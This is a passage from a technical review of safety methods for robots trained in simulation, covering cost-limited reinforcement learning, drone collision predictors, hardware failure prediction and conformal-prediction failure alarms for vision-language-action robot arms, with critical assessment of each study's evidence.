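Two simpler remedies failed. Lowering the limit in simulation, first to 7.5 and then to zero, reduced the car's real cost but did not bring it within the original limit. With the limit at zero, the training algorithm never found a policy that met it. In a simulated version of the car, quadrupling the range of throttle settings did not help.

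As and colleagues set the final value of λ on the robots themselves. They started with a large value and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the limit. They argue that the first trial is safe if the starting value is large enough, so real data is needed only to improve performance. But choosing a large enough value requires some knowledge of how wrong the simulator is. Stopping at the lowest value that passes a few trials also repeats the optimisation problem on a small scale, because a lucky set of trials can make too small a penalty look sufficient.

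Testing in a second simulator could have exposed the failures before any tests on robots. For six simulated tasks, As and colleagues trained policies and tested them in simulators with different physics. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation exceeded the cost limit in all six tasks, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it in all six. In the race-car task, the test simulator included tyre forces that every training simulator lacked. SPiDR's penalty evidently protects against some effects that the training simulators leave out, perhaps because it discourages fast driving, where tyre forces matter most.

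These tests don't show whether simulated violation rates can at least rank policies by danger. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, compared three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 runs per policy and condition in each setting. The policies were trained by supervised fine-tuning, not under a cost limit. Their overall order was the same in simulation and reality in all four matched conditions, but simulated and physical violation rates had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.91 for task success. Simulation showed a clear difference in violation rate in six cases, and the physical runs confirmed only two of them.

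Chance explains some of this, because 30 runs of a policy with a true violation rate of 20% could easily give a measured rate anywhere from 7% to 33%. The unsafe behaviours carried over to the physical arm, so the simulator was useful for finding out what could go wrong, though not how often. One policy, for example, knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the arm.

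### Identifying the real system

A policy can also adapt to the system it controls. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a network to summarise recent experience as a short list of numbers, z, that describes how the current system behaves. The policy takes z as an input, so it can act differently on a heavy robot than on a light one. After N observed steps, the estimate of z is still wrong by an average distance ε(N), and their bound on the cost is

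$$C\le d+L_c\,\varepsilon(N)$$

If L_c is 10 and the estimate is off by 0.3, the policy may exceed its cost limit by 3. The possible excess shrinks as observations accumulate. Early on, when it is largest, Han and Feng judge each action by the worst part of its predicted range of costs, and they relax this standard as N grows.

Most of the difficulty lies in the constant L_c, which is the most that the cost can change per unit of error in z. The bound assumes that a small error in identifying the system causes only a small increase in cost, which may not be true of a robot close to tipping over. Nobody can measure L_c on the real system beforehand, so Han and Feng estimate it from simulated ones. For simplicity, they use the median estimate, although L_c was higher for about half of the simulated systems.

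The bound also assumes that the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones, and that the policy stays within its cost limit on every simulated system once z is correct. A robot with a fault that no simulator included may have no correct z.

Han and Feng also ran their deployment tests in simulation, though some of the test systems were outside the training range. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting objects, and the cost limit was 10.

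| Training method | Cost in training | Cost after the move | Reward after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 9.70 | 29.62 | 91.43 |
| Randomised simulators | 9.63 | 35.92 | 83.17 |
| Randomised simulators with SPiDR's penalty | 9.95 | 11.20 | 43.44 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 9.76 | 24.07 | 12.90 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.46 | 8.86 | 49.59 |

All five methods finished training with costs just below the limit, so training cost didn't predict which policy would be dangerous. Training on randomised simulators did no better than training on one. SPiDR's penalty cut the cost by 69% compared with randomisation alone, but the cost was still slightly above the limit.

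### Testing each policy before adopting it

SPiDR and the bound for adaptive policies protect only if the simulators resemble the real system closely enough. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead tests each new policy on data from production, the setting where it will run. The method, Dejavu, requires a policy that already runs safely there. It reweights the costs recorded under that policy to estimate the new policy's costs without running it.

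If the current policy π takes a certain turn 10% of the time and the candidate π′ would take it 20% of the time, a cost that follows the turn counts double. Over several steps, the ratios multiply:

$$C(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\Bigr]$$

Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on this cost and adopts the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. The bound stays valid no matter how often engineers check it as data arrives. A bad simulator makes it harder to find candidates that pass but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

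Each test has some chance of passing an unsafe policy, and over many tests those chances add up. Dejavu therefore caps their total at 7.5% and divides it among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of that total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than 7.5%, however many tests are run. A further 2.5% covers the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. The chance that any policy in the sequence exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%.

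Tangri and Calliess trained the method 20 times on each of three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that steers around hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake with icy tiles. They deliberately made each simulator optimistic. On the lake, for example, the success rate was 50% in the simulator but 30% to 40% in production. The production environments were also simulated, so the study doesn't test a move to physical machines.

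| Method | Cost limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Met, within its 10% allowance | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR, without a test before adoption | Met | Lower than Dejavu |
| An older statistical test | Met | Barely improved on the initial policy |
| Training directly in production | Often exceeded | Highest overall |

Twenty runs can't closely confirm a 10% failure rate, since even 20 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 14%. The guarantee rests on mathematics, and one of its assumptions did not fully hold. Dejavu caps the multiplied ratios because they can become very large, but the guarantee assumes that the cap never takes effect. If the cap never took effect, the average ratio would be 1; it was 0.98 on the lake, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.80 for the running robot.

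Any shortfall makes a candidate look safer than it is. If the running robot's shortfall were the same at every step, the estimated cost could be up to 20 too low, compared with a limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because that worst case assumes the maximum cost at every step. In separate test runs, which measured each policy's cost directly, violations also stayed within the allowance.

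The paper also gives a bound on the extra cost after a move, but a test is more useful because the bound can be very loose. Suppose γ is 0.99, the maximum cost is 1 per step, and the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by an average of one percentage point. The bound then allows an extra cost of 99, when the highest possible discounted total is 100.

### The price of caution

In Han and Feng's goal task, SPiDR's penalty reduced the reward by 48% compared with randomisation alone, and the robot sometimes stopped completely to avoid any cost. They also tested a driving task with a cost limit of 20, where the cost was the inverse of time-to-collision. The penalty lowered the cost from 21.58 to 18.53 and the reward from 405 to 280. Rewards varied so much that the size of this loss is uncertain.

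As and colleagues found that the penalty reduced performance much less on their robots. The Go1 followed commands about as well with the penalty as without it. The car did better with the penalty, because without it the car drove faster and often overshot the goal. Part of the difference may be that Han and Feng varied their simulators more widely, which increases disagreement and therefore the penalty.

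*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned to avoid obstacles in randomised simulators. In simulation, its policy committed far fewer violations than a conventional one, again with little loss of reward. On hardware, the drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. This shows that the policy can transfer, but it doesn't measure how often the policy fails.

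Tuning the penalty can also involve risky trials in production. When Tangri and Calliess set up SPiDR for their comparison, its rule of thumb gave λ values of 7, 0.66 and 120 for the three tasks, but they used 0.1, 0.1 and 5. On the lake, the suggested value made the limit impossible to meet even in the simulator. They chose the final values by trying several in production and keeping those with the fewest violations. Tangri and Calliess list SPiDR as using no production data, but they don't count these trials, in which some policies could have exceeded the limit.

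Dejavu did not need this tuning for each task, but for the running robot it used an average of 9.57 million production steps per run. At 50 steps a second, a physical robot would need about 53 hours to collect them. It would be working under an accepted policy while it did so, which makes collecting the data less of a burden if the robot has useful work to do.

Engineers can also start with a cautious policy and keep training it in the new environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tested this on policies first trained with SPiDR. They reached nearly the best possible reward without exceeding the limit during the further training, though the tests only moved policies between simulators.

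Which method is better depends largely on whether a safe policy already exists. If a robot is about to make its first move outside the simulator, Dejavu has no data to use, and a large penalty is the better protection even if it halves the reward. Once a cautious policy is running safely, testing its successors on real data is a better way to recover the lost reward than lowering the penalty and watching for violations.

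## Collision and failure predictors tried on real robots

Researchers in Norway trained a collision predictor for small drones in simulation, and it guided real drones through corridors and a mine. Researchers at MIT also built failure predictors for a robot arm and a model car from simulation alone, but these missed most of the failures on the physical machines.

### Scoring manoeuvres from a depth image

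A robot can learn to predict collisions from its own collisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) proposed having a robot move slowly while its predictions were uncertain, so that early collisions would do little damage. In *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022), Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues collected the collisions in a simulator instead. A simulated drone flew random manoeuvres among random obstacles until it hit something or ran out of time, which produced about 1.5 million training examples.

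The ORACLE system uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. One part of its neural network summarises the depth image and combines this summary with the drone's estimated forward speed and turning rate. A second part takes a candidate manoeuvre (a fixed speed and steering angle) and predicts the chance of a collision at each of the next 18 steps. ORACLE does this for 64 manoeuvres, all within the camera's view, and needs no map.

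If p_i is the predicted chance of a collision at step i, the collision cost of a manoeuvre is

$$c=\sum_{i=1}^{18} p_i\,e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

where λ is positive, so earlier collisions count more. The drone finds the lowest cost among the 64 manoeuvres and discards any that exceed it by more than a set margin. From the rest, it picks the manoeuvre closest to its goal direction, flies the first step and starts again.

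Depth images narrow the gap between simulator and reality because they leave out colour, texture and lighting, which are hard to simulate. A pillar two metres away looks much the same in a simulated depth image as in a real one. The main remaining difference is that real depth cameras lose detail and leave gaps, for example on reflective surfaces.

Nguyen and colleagues used a filter to fill these gaps before the image reached the network. They also trained the network on obstacles with holes too small for the drone or barely large enough, so it would avoid openings that might only be missing readings. In the mine, this kept the drone from steering into a fence.

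### Uncertainty in the drone's motion and in the network

The estimated speed may be wrong, especially in the dark, where the drone has few visual features to track. ORACLE therefore repeats each prediction for five combinations of speed and turning rate, spread around the estimate according to its uncertainty. It also runs the image network five times with dropout, as on the Donkey Car. This gives 25 costs for each manoeuvre, or 1,600 per decision, and the whole cycle takes about 47 milliseconds. The final score is

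$$c^{*}=\bar c+\alpha\sqrt{V}$$

where c̄ is the average cost, V is its total variance and α sets how cautious the drone is. Suppose one manoeuvre has an average cost of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.08 and 0.06. With α at 1, the scores are 0.12 and 0.14, so the manoeuvre with the higher average cost becomes the safer choice.

Nguyen and colleagues compared ORACLE with a version that ignored uncertainty, using 20 simulated flights for each. Neither version crashed when the obstacles were familiar and the speed readings were perfect. When the obstacles were new and the speed readings were 1 m/s too low, at a target speed of only 1.25 m/s, the simpler version crashed in every flight and ORACLE crashed in 10. The test changed the obstacles and the readings together, so it doesn't show which of the two problems the uncertainty estimates helped with.

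The physical tests were much smaller. The drone flew through a corridor with unfamiliar obstacles and travelled 110 metres through a narrow mine near Trondheim. Both flights went well, but two are too few to establish a collision rate.

### Thin obstacles

A thin rod or branch covers so few pixels that a network can leave it out and still reproduce most of the image correctly. In *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023) replaced ORACLE's image network with an autoencoder that compresses each depth image to 128 numbers. They trained it on about 66,000 images, nearly half of them real, and excluded missing pixels when measuring its errors. They still trained the collision predictor only on simulated flights.

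To make thin obstacles count more, the method gives each pixel of a labelled obstacle a weight of 6,000 divided by the obstacle's size in pixels, with a minimum of 15. A rod covering 100 of the image's 129,600 pixels gets a weight of 60 per pixel, compared with 1 for the background. On real images, this cut the reconstruction error for thin obstacles by 59% but raised the error over the whole image by 20%. Obstacles of 40 pixels or fewer get no extra weight because they might be sensor noise, so the method helps least with the thinnest branches.

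In the densest simulated course, the new system completed 60% of 20 flights and the old one 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new system also avoided every obstacle, including some only 2.5 cm wide, in two physical corridor flights of about 50 and 20 metres. On depth images from those flights, the old network marked as safe some manoeuvres that could have hit obstacles, but Kulkarni and colleagues had switched off its gap-filling filter for this comparison.

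### Forest flights

*Uncertainty-Aware Visually-Attentive Navigation Using Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents a later version of ORACLE. Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues report in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) that this version crossed about 60 metres of dense Finnish forest in a single flight. They tested it, with the new autoencoder, on repeated 60-metre flights in another dense forest, in Helsinki, and compared it with a version fine-tuned for forests and with their own improved system, DeFoP.

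| System | Forest | Target speed | Flights completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dense | 1.0 m/s | 5 of 15 |
| Fine-tuned | Dense | 1.0 m/s | 8 of 15 |
| DeFoP | Dense | 1.0 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| DeFoP | Dense | 1.3 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| DeFoP | Medium | 1.0 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| DeFoP | Very difficult | 1.0 m/s | 12 of 15 |

The original system failed about once every 63 metres. A system with that record would still complete a 60-metre flight one time in three, so one success is weak evidence. DeFoP's 30 flights without a failure in the same forest are much stronger evidence, though they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

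Del Col and colleagues counted a flight as failed if it ended in a collision or because the drone could not proceed safely, and they don't report the two separately. They attribute the original system's failures mainly to thin branches and cluttered, poorly lit vegetation. In the very difficult forest, DeFoP's main problem was missing or noisy depth readings. That forest had fewer trees than the dense one, but many of its branches were too thin for the camera to detect reliably.

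DeFoP fills in missing pixels near obstacles less than two metres away, but it can't restore a branch that is completely absent from the image. Del Col and colleagues write that these gaps sometimes made the predictions too optimistic.

They had also noticed the collision network proposing unsafe manoeuvres, so they added a supervisor that doesn't use learning. It divides the depth image into sectors and blocks any sector where enough pixels are closer than a minimum distance, plus neighbouring sectors to allow for the drone's size. They describe this as a formal guarantee of safety, but it can only hold for obstacles that appear in the depth image. The network uses the same camera, so both can miss a branch that doesn't appear in the image.

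DeFoP also tracked its own motion better, made sharper turns, changed its decisions less often and updated its predictions 10 times a second instead of four. Del Col and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the increase from 5 to 15 completed flights shows that the whole system improved, but not how much more accurate its danger estimate became.

### Nobody checked the probabilities

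None of these three drone papers compares predicted collision probabilities with how often collisions occurred. Nguyen and colleagues report 98.15% accuracy on held-out simulated data, but that measures whether predictions fall on the correct side of a threshold.

The predicted collision probabilities are probably too high in ordinary flight. Nguyen and colleagues balanced their training data so that about half of the examples contained a collision, then gave collisions extra weight. If only one manoeuvre in 100 ends in a collision, correcting for the base rate turns a score of 50% from balanced data into 1%, and correcting for the extra weight would lower it further. Del Col and colleagues raised the scores further by training with a larger safety margin around the drone.

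This matters little to ORACLE because it compares manoeuvres with one another, so adding the same amount to every cost would not change its choice. It does need to rank the manoeuvres available at each moment well, and a missing branch spoils the ranking by making a dangerous path look as safe as an open one.

Some newer drones depend on the actual value of a predicted collision probability. *SIGN* (2025) adjusts a planned movement until that probability falls below 0.5, and stops the drone's forward motion if five adjustments aren't enough. *Omni-IGN* (2026) uses the same procedure with a threshold of 0.65, and its drone reached the goal in 86 of 90 simulated flights. If the probabilities shift when such a drone leaves the simulator, it may stop too often or too late.

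Researchers could check calibration without flying the dangerous manoeuvres. They could scan a forest plot with a precise laser, replay the recorded depth images through the network, and use the scan to calculate which candidate manoeuvres would have hit something. The drone's own depth camera would be a poor reference, since it misses the same branches that are missing from the network's input.

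### Choosing the next hardware run

The MIT study *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) uses a run's starting conditions to predict whether the whole run will fail. It tested the racing car described earlier and a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block to a target. In both cases, the "true system" was the physical machine. The arm's simulator modelled the block and the tip that pushed it, but not the arm itself or how far it could reach. Failure meant performing the task poorly, such as missing the target with the block, and did not necessarily involve harm.

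The researchers first simulated 900 combinations of starting conditions at several noise levels to find the failures that the simulator could predict. They then made 10 initial physical runs on the arm and 20 on the car, in conditions that the simulator predicted to be safe. They favoured runs with a wide range of block positions or large steering angles, where unmodelled problems seemed more likely to appear.

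Next, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates risk at untested points from results at nearby ones. They used it to choose 10 more runs on each machine, one at a time. For each run, they took the conditions that the model predicted to be safe, divided them into clusters and chose the cluster centre farthest from anything already tested:

$$z_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{z\in C}\ \min_{q\in T}\lVert z-q\rVert^2$$

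where C is the set of cluster centres and T is the set of tested conditions. After each run they refitted the model. Testing only the conditions predicted to be safe makes sense because that is where missed failures are. A search of the conditions predicted to fail would find only false alarms.

They tested the final models on 20 new physical runs per machine, with randomly chosen conditions.

| Machine | Actual outcome | Correct using simulation only | Correct after adding physical runs |
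|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Failure | 11% | 89% |
| Arm | Success | 91% | 82% |
| Car | Failure | 36% | 100% |
| Car | Success | 100% | 100% |

The arm's percentages correspond to 9 failures and 11 successes. Simulation predicted one of the failures, while the corrected model predicted eight but raised one more false alarm than simulation did. The improvement is large, but with only nine failures, the corrected model's true detection rate could be from about 52% to nearly 100%.

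The two simulators were probably wrong in different ways. The car's simulated risk rose with speed and curve width, as its real risk did, so a lower threshold might have caught many of the missed failures. The arm's extra failures came from limits on its reach, which its simulator left out, so there was no reason to expect higher simulated risk where the arm would fail.

### Follow-up work on a walking robot

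In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to help choose physical tests, without assuming that simulated failures will also happen in the physical system. They train a network on the physical results so far and adjust its predictions using simulated results for similar conditions. They then choose tests that are likely to fail but differ from those already tried.

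How much the simulator helps depends on its correlation ρ with the network's predictions. With n paired results and k further results from simulation alone, the variance of the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2\right)$$

where Y is the network's prediction of how badly the real system will do. With a correlation of 0.5, simulation can remove at most 25% of the variance, and with 0.15 only about 2%. If the network is wrong on average, the adjustment doesn't correct it.

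The experiments roughly followed this pattern. In a test that paired real driving images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and the share of failures that the network recognised rose from 18% to 49%. In a test of driving plans, the correlation was about 0.15. The method found failures in 32% of tests with the simulator's help and 35% without it, but the failures it found with the simulator were more varied.

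The only physical test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. After 10 random runs and 20 chosen ones, the network predicted failures with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for a rival method. Parashar and colleagues repeated the experiment only twice.

The robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and its obstacle avoidance stopped it when a fast command took it close to a box. The test counted these stops as failures to follow the command, though most people wouldn't call them dangerous. The simulated robot also used a different controller from the physical one, so the experiment didn't isolate errors in the simulated physics.

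### Missing readings and missing physics

The drone predictor kept more of its accuracy in the real world mainly because its simulator included most of what causes a collision. Whether a slow drone collides depends largely on geometry, and Nguyen and colleagues had tuned the simulated flight controllers to match the real ones. The simulators for the arm and the car left out the physics that made those machines fail.

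Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, trained a wheeled robot in simulation with a laser scanner that matched the real one. The learned policy still failed on both routes through a cluttered office, where the obstacles looked very different from the simulated ones. When they trained several policies and relied more on a conventional controller wherever the policies were uncertain, the robot completed both routes in about half the time the controller took alone.

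A sensor also can't detect anything outside its view. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) attributes most collisions of simulation-trained drones in tight spaces to movement in directions the camera doesn't cover. When a drone was trained to face the way it was flying and avoid moving sideways, its collision rate in simulation was 65% lower than that of the best earlier method.

These errors need different tests. For missing physics, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending the same commands to the simulated and physical robots and comparing their responses. This could have revealed the car's tyre slip and the arm's limited reach before anyone trained a failure predictor. For failures that depend on the surroundings, it recommends reporting results separately for each condition. Drone developers could do this on the ground by placing rods of different widths in front of the depth camera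 and recording the distance at which each one disappears.

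## Failure alarms for robot arms on unfamiliar tasks

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into movements of a robot arm. Developers train it on many tasks and hope it will also carry out instructions that were not in its training. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed 80–90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 30–60% of the time on new ones.

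Researchers have therefore built alarms that predict, while the arm is moving, whether it will fail. Many are probes that read the model's internal activations, much like the probes used on language models. Developers train these alarms and set their thresholds on old tasks, then rely on them for new ones.

### Task failure and harm

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard separately from task failure, as an event that risks damage or loss of control. Hazards include collisions, an arm that gets stuck or moves uncontrollably, and objects that the arm drops or knocks over. An arm can fail harmlessly by closing its gripper on nothing, or it can knock over a glass while reaching for a mushroom and still complete its task.

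An alarm trained on recorded failures learns mainly from mistakes that cause no obvious damage. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs by what went wrong. In their largest set of simulated runs, the arm handled the wrong object in 37% of failures and knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object in 11%. On a physical arm, 57% of failures were bad grasps, and 9% involved a displaced or dropped object.

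A failure alarm can still give some protection. Lou and colleagues used SAFE, Gu and colleagues' alarm, to stop a simulated arm. The share of runs with a collision or other hazard to the arm itself fell from 20.8% to 4.7%, and the share with a dropped or toppled object fell from 30.2% to 10.7%. Good prediction may not explain all of these drops, because an arm that stops early has less time to hit anything. SAFE did worse with objects because its score often rose only after the arm had dropped something.

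### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Most of these alarms use conformal prediction to choose a threshold. In its simplest form, with a false-alarm limit of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in training the alarm.
2. Record the highest failure score that each run reached.
3. Sort the 99 peak scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as a run's score exceeds the threshold.

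A new successful run brings the total to 100. If it resembles the others, its peak is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks between 91 and 100, which has a 10% chance. In general, with n successful runs and a limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developers might have collected. The threshold from any one set could easily have a real false-alarm rate anywhere from 5% to 17%, and for nearly half of the sets the rate is above 10%.

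The method also gives no guarantee about missed failures, because it uses only successful runs. An alarm with random scores would meet the same limit but catch only about one failure in ten.

The argument about ranks holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. A new task breaks this assumption. Suppose the 99 earlier runs all involved picking up cups, and the robot now has to unfold a cloth. Even when it succeeds, it may hesitate and change its grip, and its activations may resemble those that came before failures with cups. If 40% of successful cloth runs peak above the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 40%, but you can't tell this from the original calculation. Some conformal methods adjust their thresholds as conditions change, but the alarms described here use thresholds fixed in advance.

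### SAFE on familiar and new tasks

Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on successful and failed runs from several tasks. They had noticed that when a model was failing, its activations often moved into the same region whatever the task, which suggested that one alarm could serve many tasks. The simpler of SAFE's two versions scores each step separately and adds up the scores as the run goes on. The alarm threshold also changes during the run, based on the typical scores of successful runs at each moment.

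In one of the simulators, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out. An alarm that only counted seconds would have looked perfect. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut every run of a task to the length of that task's shortest run before measuring how well the scores ranked them.

| Robot model | Setting | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
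|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulator | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0 | Simulator | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0-FAST | Simulator | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| Reproduction of π0 | Second simulator | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST | Physical arm | 0.868 | 0.642 |

The table gives results for the simpler version. In simulation, the ranking carried over to new tasks fairly well, but those tasks came from the same benchmark as the familiar ones. On the physical arm, its accuracy on new tasks fell much closer to chance. That test used 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and held out three at a time. Gu and colleagues suggest that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

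The thresholds carried over less reliably than the simulated rankings. When Gu and colleagues set them on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step. The arm had hardly moved, so the alarm was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position rather than a developing mistake. Such a warning could help a person decide whether to let the robot start, but not when to step in.

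SAFE needs examples of failure, and collecting them can damage the robot. Other alarms learn from successful behaviour alone, but they have the same problem as SelfOracle in the driving simulator, where unfamiliar images were often safe. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also highly uncertain, which should reduce false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises one when either the activations are unusual or successive plans contradict each other, which should reduce missed failures, because some begin without any visible anomaly. Both systems set their thresholds with conformal prediction, so a new task can make those thresholds unreliable too.

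### Learning from the steps before a failure

A robot may perform well for 20 seconds before it drops a bowl, so researchers have to decide which steps of a failed run to label as failure. SAFE labels every step that way. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object that this trains the alarm to treat normal behaviour as failure, which makes it fire too early or too late. They label a step as failure only once the robot has clearly gone wrong.

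Podolinsky and colleagues do nearly the opposite with their probe, VLA-TuG. They label every step before the mistake as failure and discard the steps after it. They argue that a probe trained on activations recorded after a mistake learns what a failed run looks like, when it needs to learn what leads up to one. The two approaches suit different purposes, since Ma and colleagues want to locate the moment of failure and Podolinsky and colleagues want to predict it.

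To test this, Podolinsky and colleagues built a dataset of 3,180 simulated runs by two robot models. They used Google's Gemini model to label when and how each failed run went wrong from the videos, for less than $50 in total. Relying on a model for these times is a weakness, because they determine which alarms count as early. However, shifting all the times later by up to two seconds did not change VLA-TuG's rank on the largest benchmark, LIBERO-X.

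The main measure is the share of failures that the probe catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An alarm that fires equally often in successful runs and ahead of failures would score 20. On LIBERO-X, every alternative to VLA-TuG's labels that Podolinsky and colleagues tried scored lower, by 24% to 50% on average. The next table compares VLA-TuG with the better of SAFE's two versions in each setting.

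| What was new | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| Combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 46.2 |
| An entire skill, such as stacking | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Individual tasks on a physical arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG has a clear lead only when the whole skill is new. Both probes give much less early warning on new tasks, and on the physical arm neither does much better than 20.

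VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which an operator could use to know whether to expect a missed grasp or a falling object. On new simulated tasks, its top three predictions included the right type 56–60% of the time, averaged over the types, compared with 43% for random guessing. On new physical tasks, they included it 70% of the time, compared with 60% for random guessing. The predicted type is therefore a weak basis for deciding which alarms warn of dangerous failures.

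### Limits on false alarms and missed warnings

Podolinsky and colleagues replaced ordinary conformal prediction with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which limits two errors together. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures that the alarm must catch before they happen. The procedure then tries 181 possible thresholds on runs set aside for the purpose. For each threshold h, it counts the false alarms a among n_s successful runs, and the failures m, out of n_f, that had no alarm in time. It then calculates

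$$p(h)=\max\bigl\{\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n_s,\alpha)\le a],\ \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n_f,1-\beta)\le m]\bigr\}$$

where Bin(n, q) is the number of events in n independent trials that each have probability q. A small p(h) means that counts this low would be very unlikely if either error rate were really at its limit or beyond. A threshold passes only if p(h) is at most 0.0025, a strict standard that allows for the number of thresholds tested. The procedure picks the passing threshold that catches the most failures early. If none passes, it abstains and gives no threshold at all. For new runs of familiar tasks, both limits then hold with at least 90% confidence.

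The test is strict. With 80 successful runs and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold passes only if at most six runs (7.5%) raise an alarm, and if the limit is 10%, at most one run can.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, training and calibrating the probe once per run with some tasks held out. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest early-warning target that the procedure could certify in at least half of the runs.

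| False-alarm limit | Early-warning target | Runs certified | New tasks: false-alarm limit held | New tasks: early-warning target held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
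| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run that Learn-then-Test certified, while the ordinary conformal method based on peak scores met its false-alarm limit in only 57–71% of runs. That result is consistent with the ordinary method's guarantee, which covers only the average false-alarm rate. The average was never more than 0.1 percentage points above the limit. Learn-then-Test's guarantee is stronger because it covers each individual threshold.

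On new tasks, with false-alarm limits ranging from 15% to 50%, the limit held in 40–86% of certified runs. With the ordinary method, it held in 0–21% of runs. With a second conformal method, whose threshold varies over time like SAFE's, it held in at most 29%.

These percentages cover only certified runs, so they leave out every run in which the procedure abstained. Out of all 14 runs, the procedure produced a threshold that met the false-alarm limit on new tasks in only four to six, or 29–43%. That is still better than the ordinary method, which never abstains. Abstaining is also useful because the developer learns before deployment that the probe can't meet the requirement.

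Much of the remaining advantage seems to come from stricter thresholds. With a 20% limit, certified probes raised false alarms in 15.5% of successful runs on new tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. The ordinary method with a 10% limit did almost the same, with 15.6% and 35.3%, although those averages cover all 14 runs instead of seven. Certification leaves a margin below the limit, and the change of task uses up some or all of it. The guarantee doesn't cover new tasks, so there is no theorem for how large that margin has to be.

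The certified targets are also modest for a safety device. A probe certified at 20% and 35% may fail to warn in time of almost two thirds of failures. No result for the physical arm is certified, because each test on it had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the threshold. With 13 such runs and a 30% limit, even a threshold that none of them crossed could not be certified.

Because both errors are limited, Podolinsky and colleagues can use the precision formula from the start of this reference to calculate a minimum for the share of alarms that are correct. The minimum is 58–71% on LIBERO-X, where the robot failed in about 58% of its runs. The 20% and 35% targets give the 71% figure, but with the same targets, the minimum would be 8% for a robot that fails in only 5% of runs.

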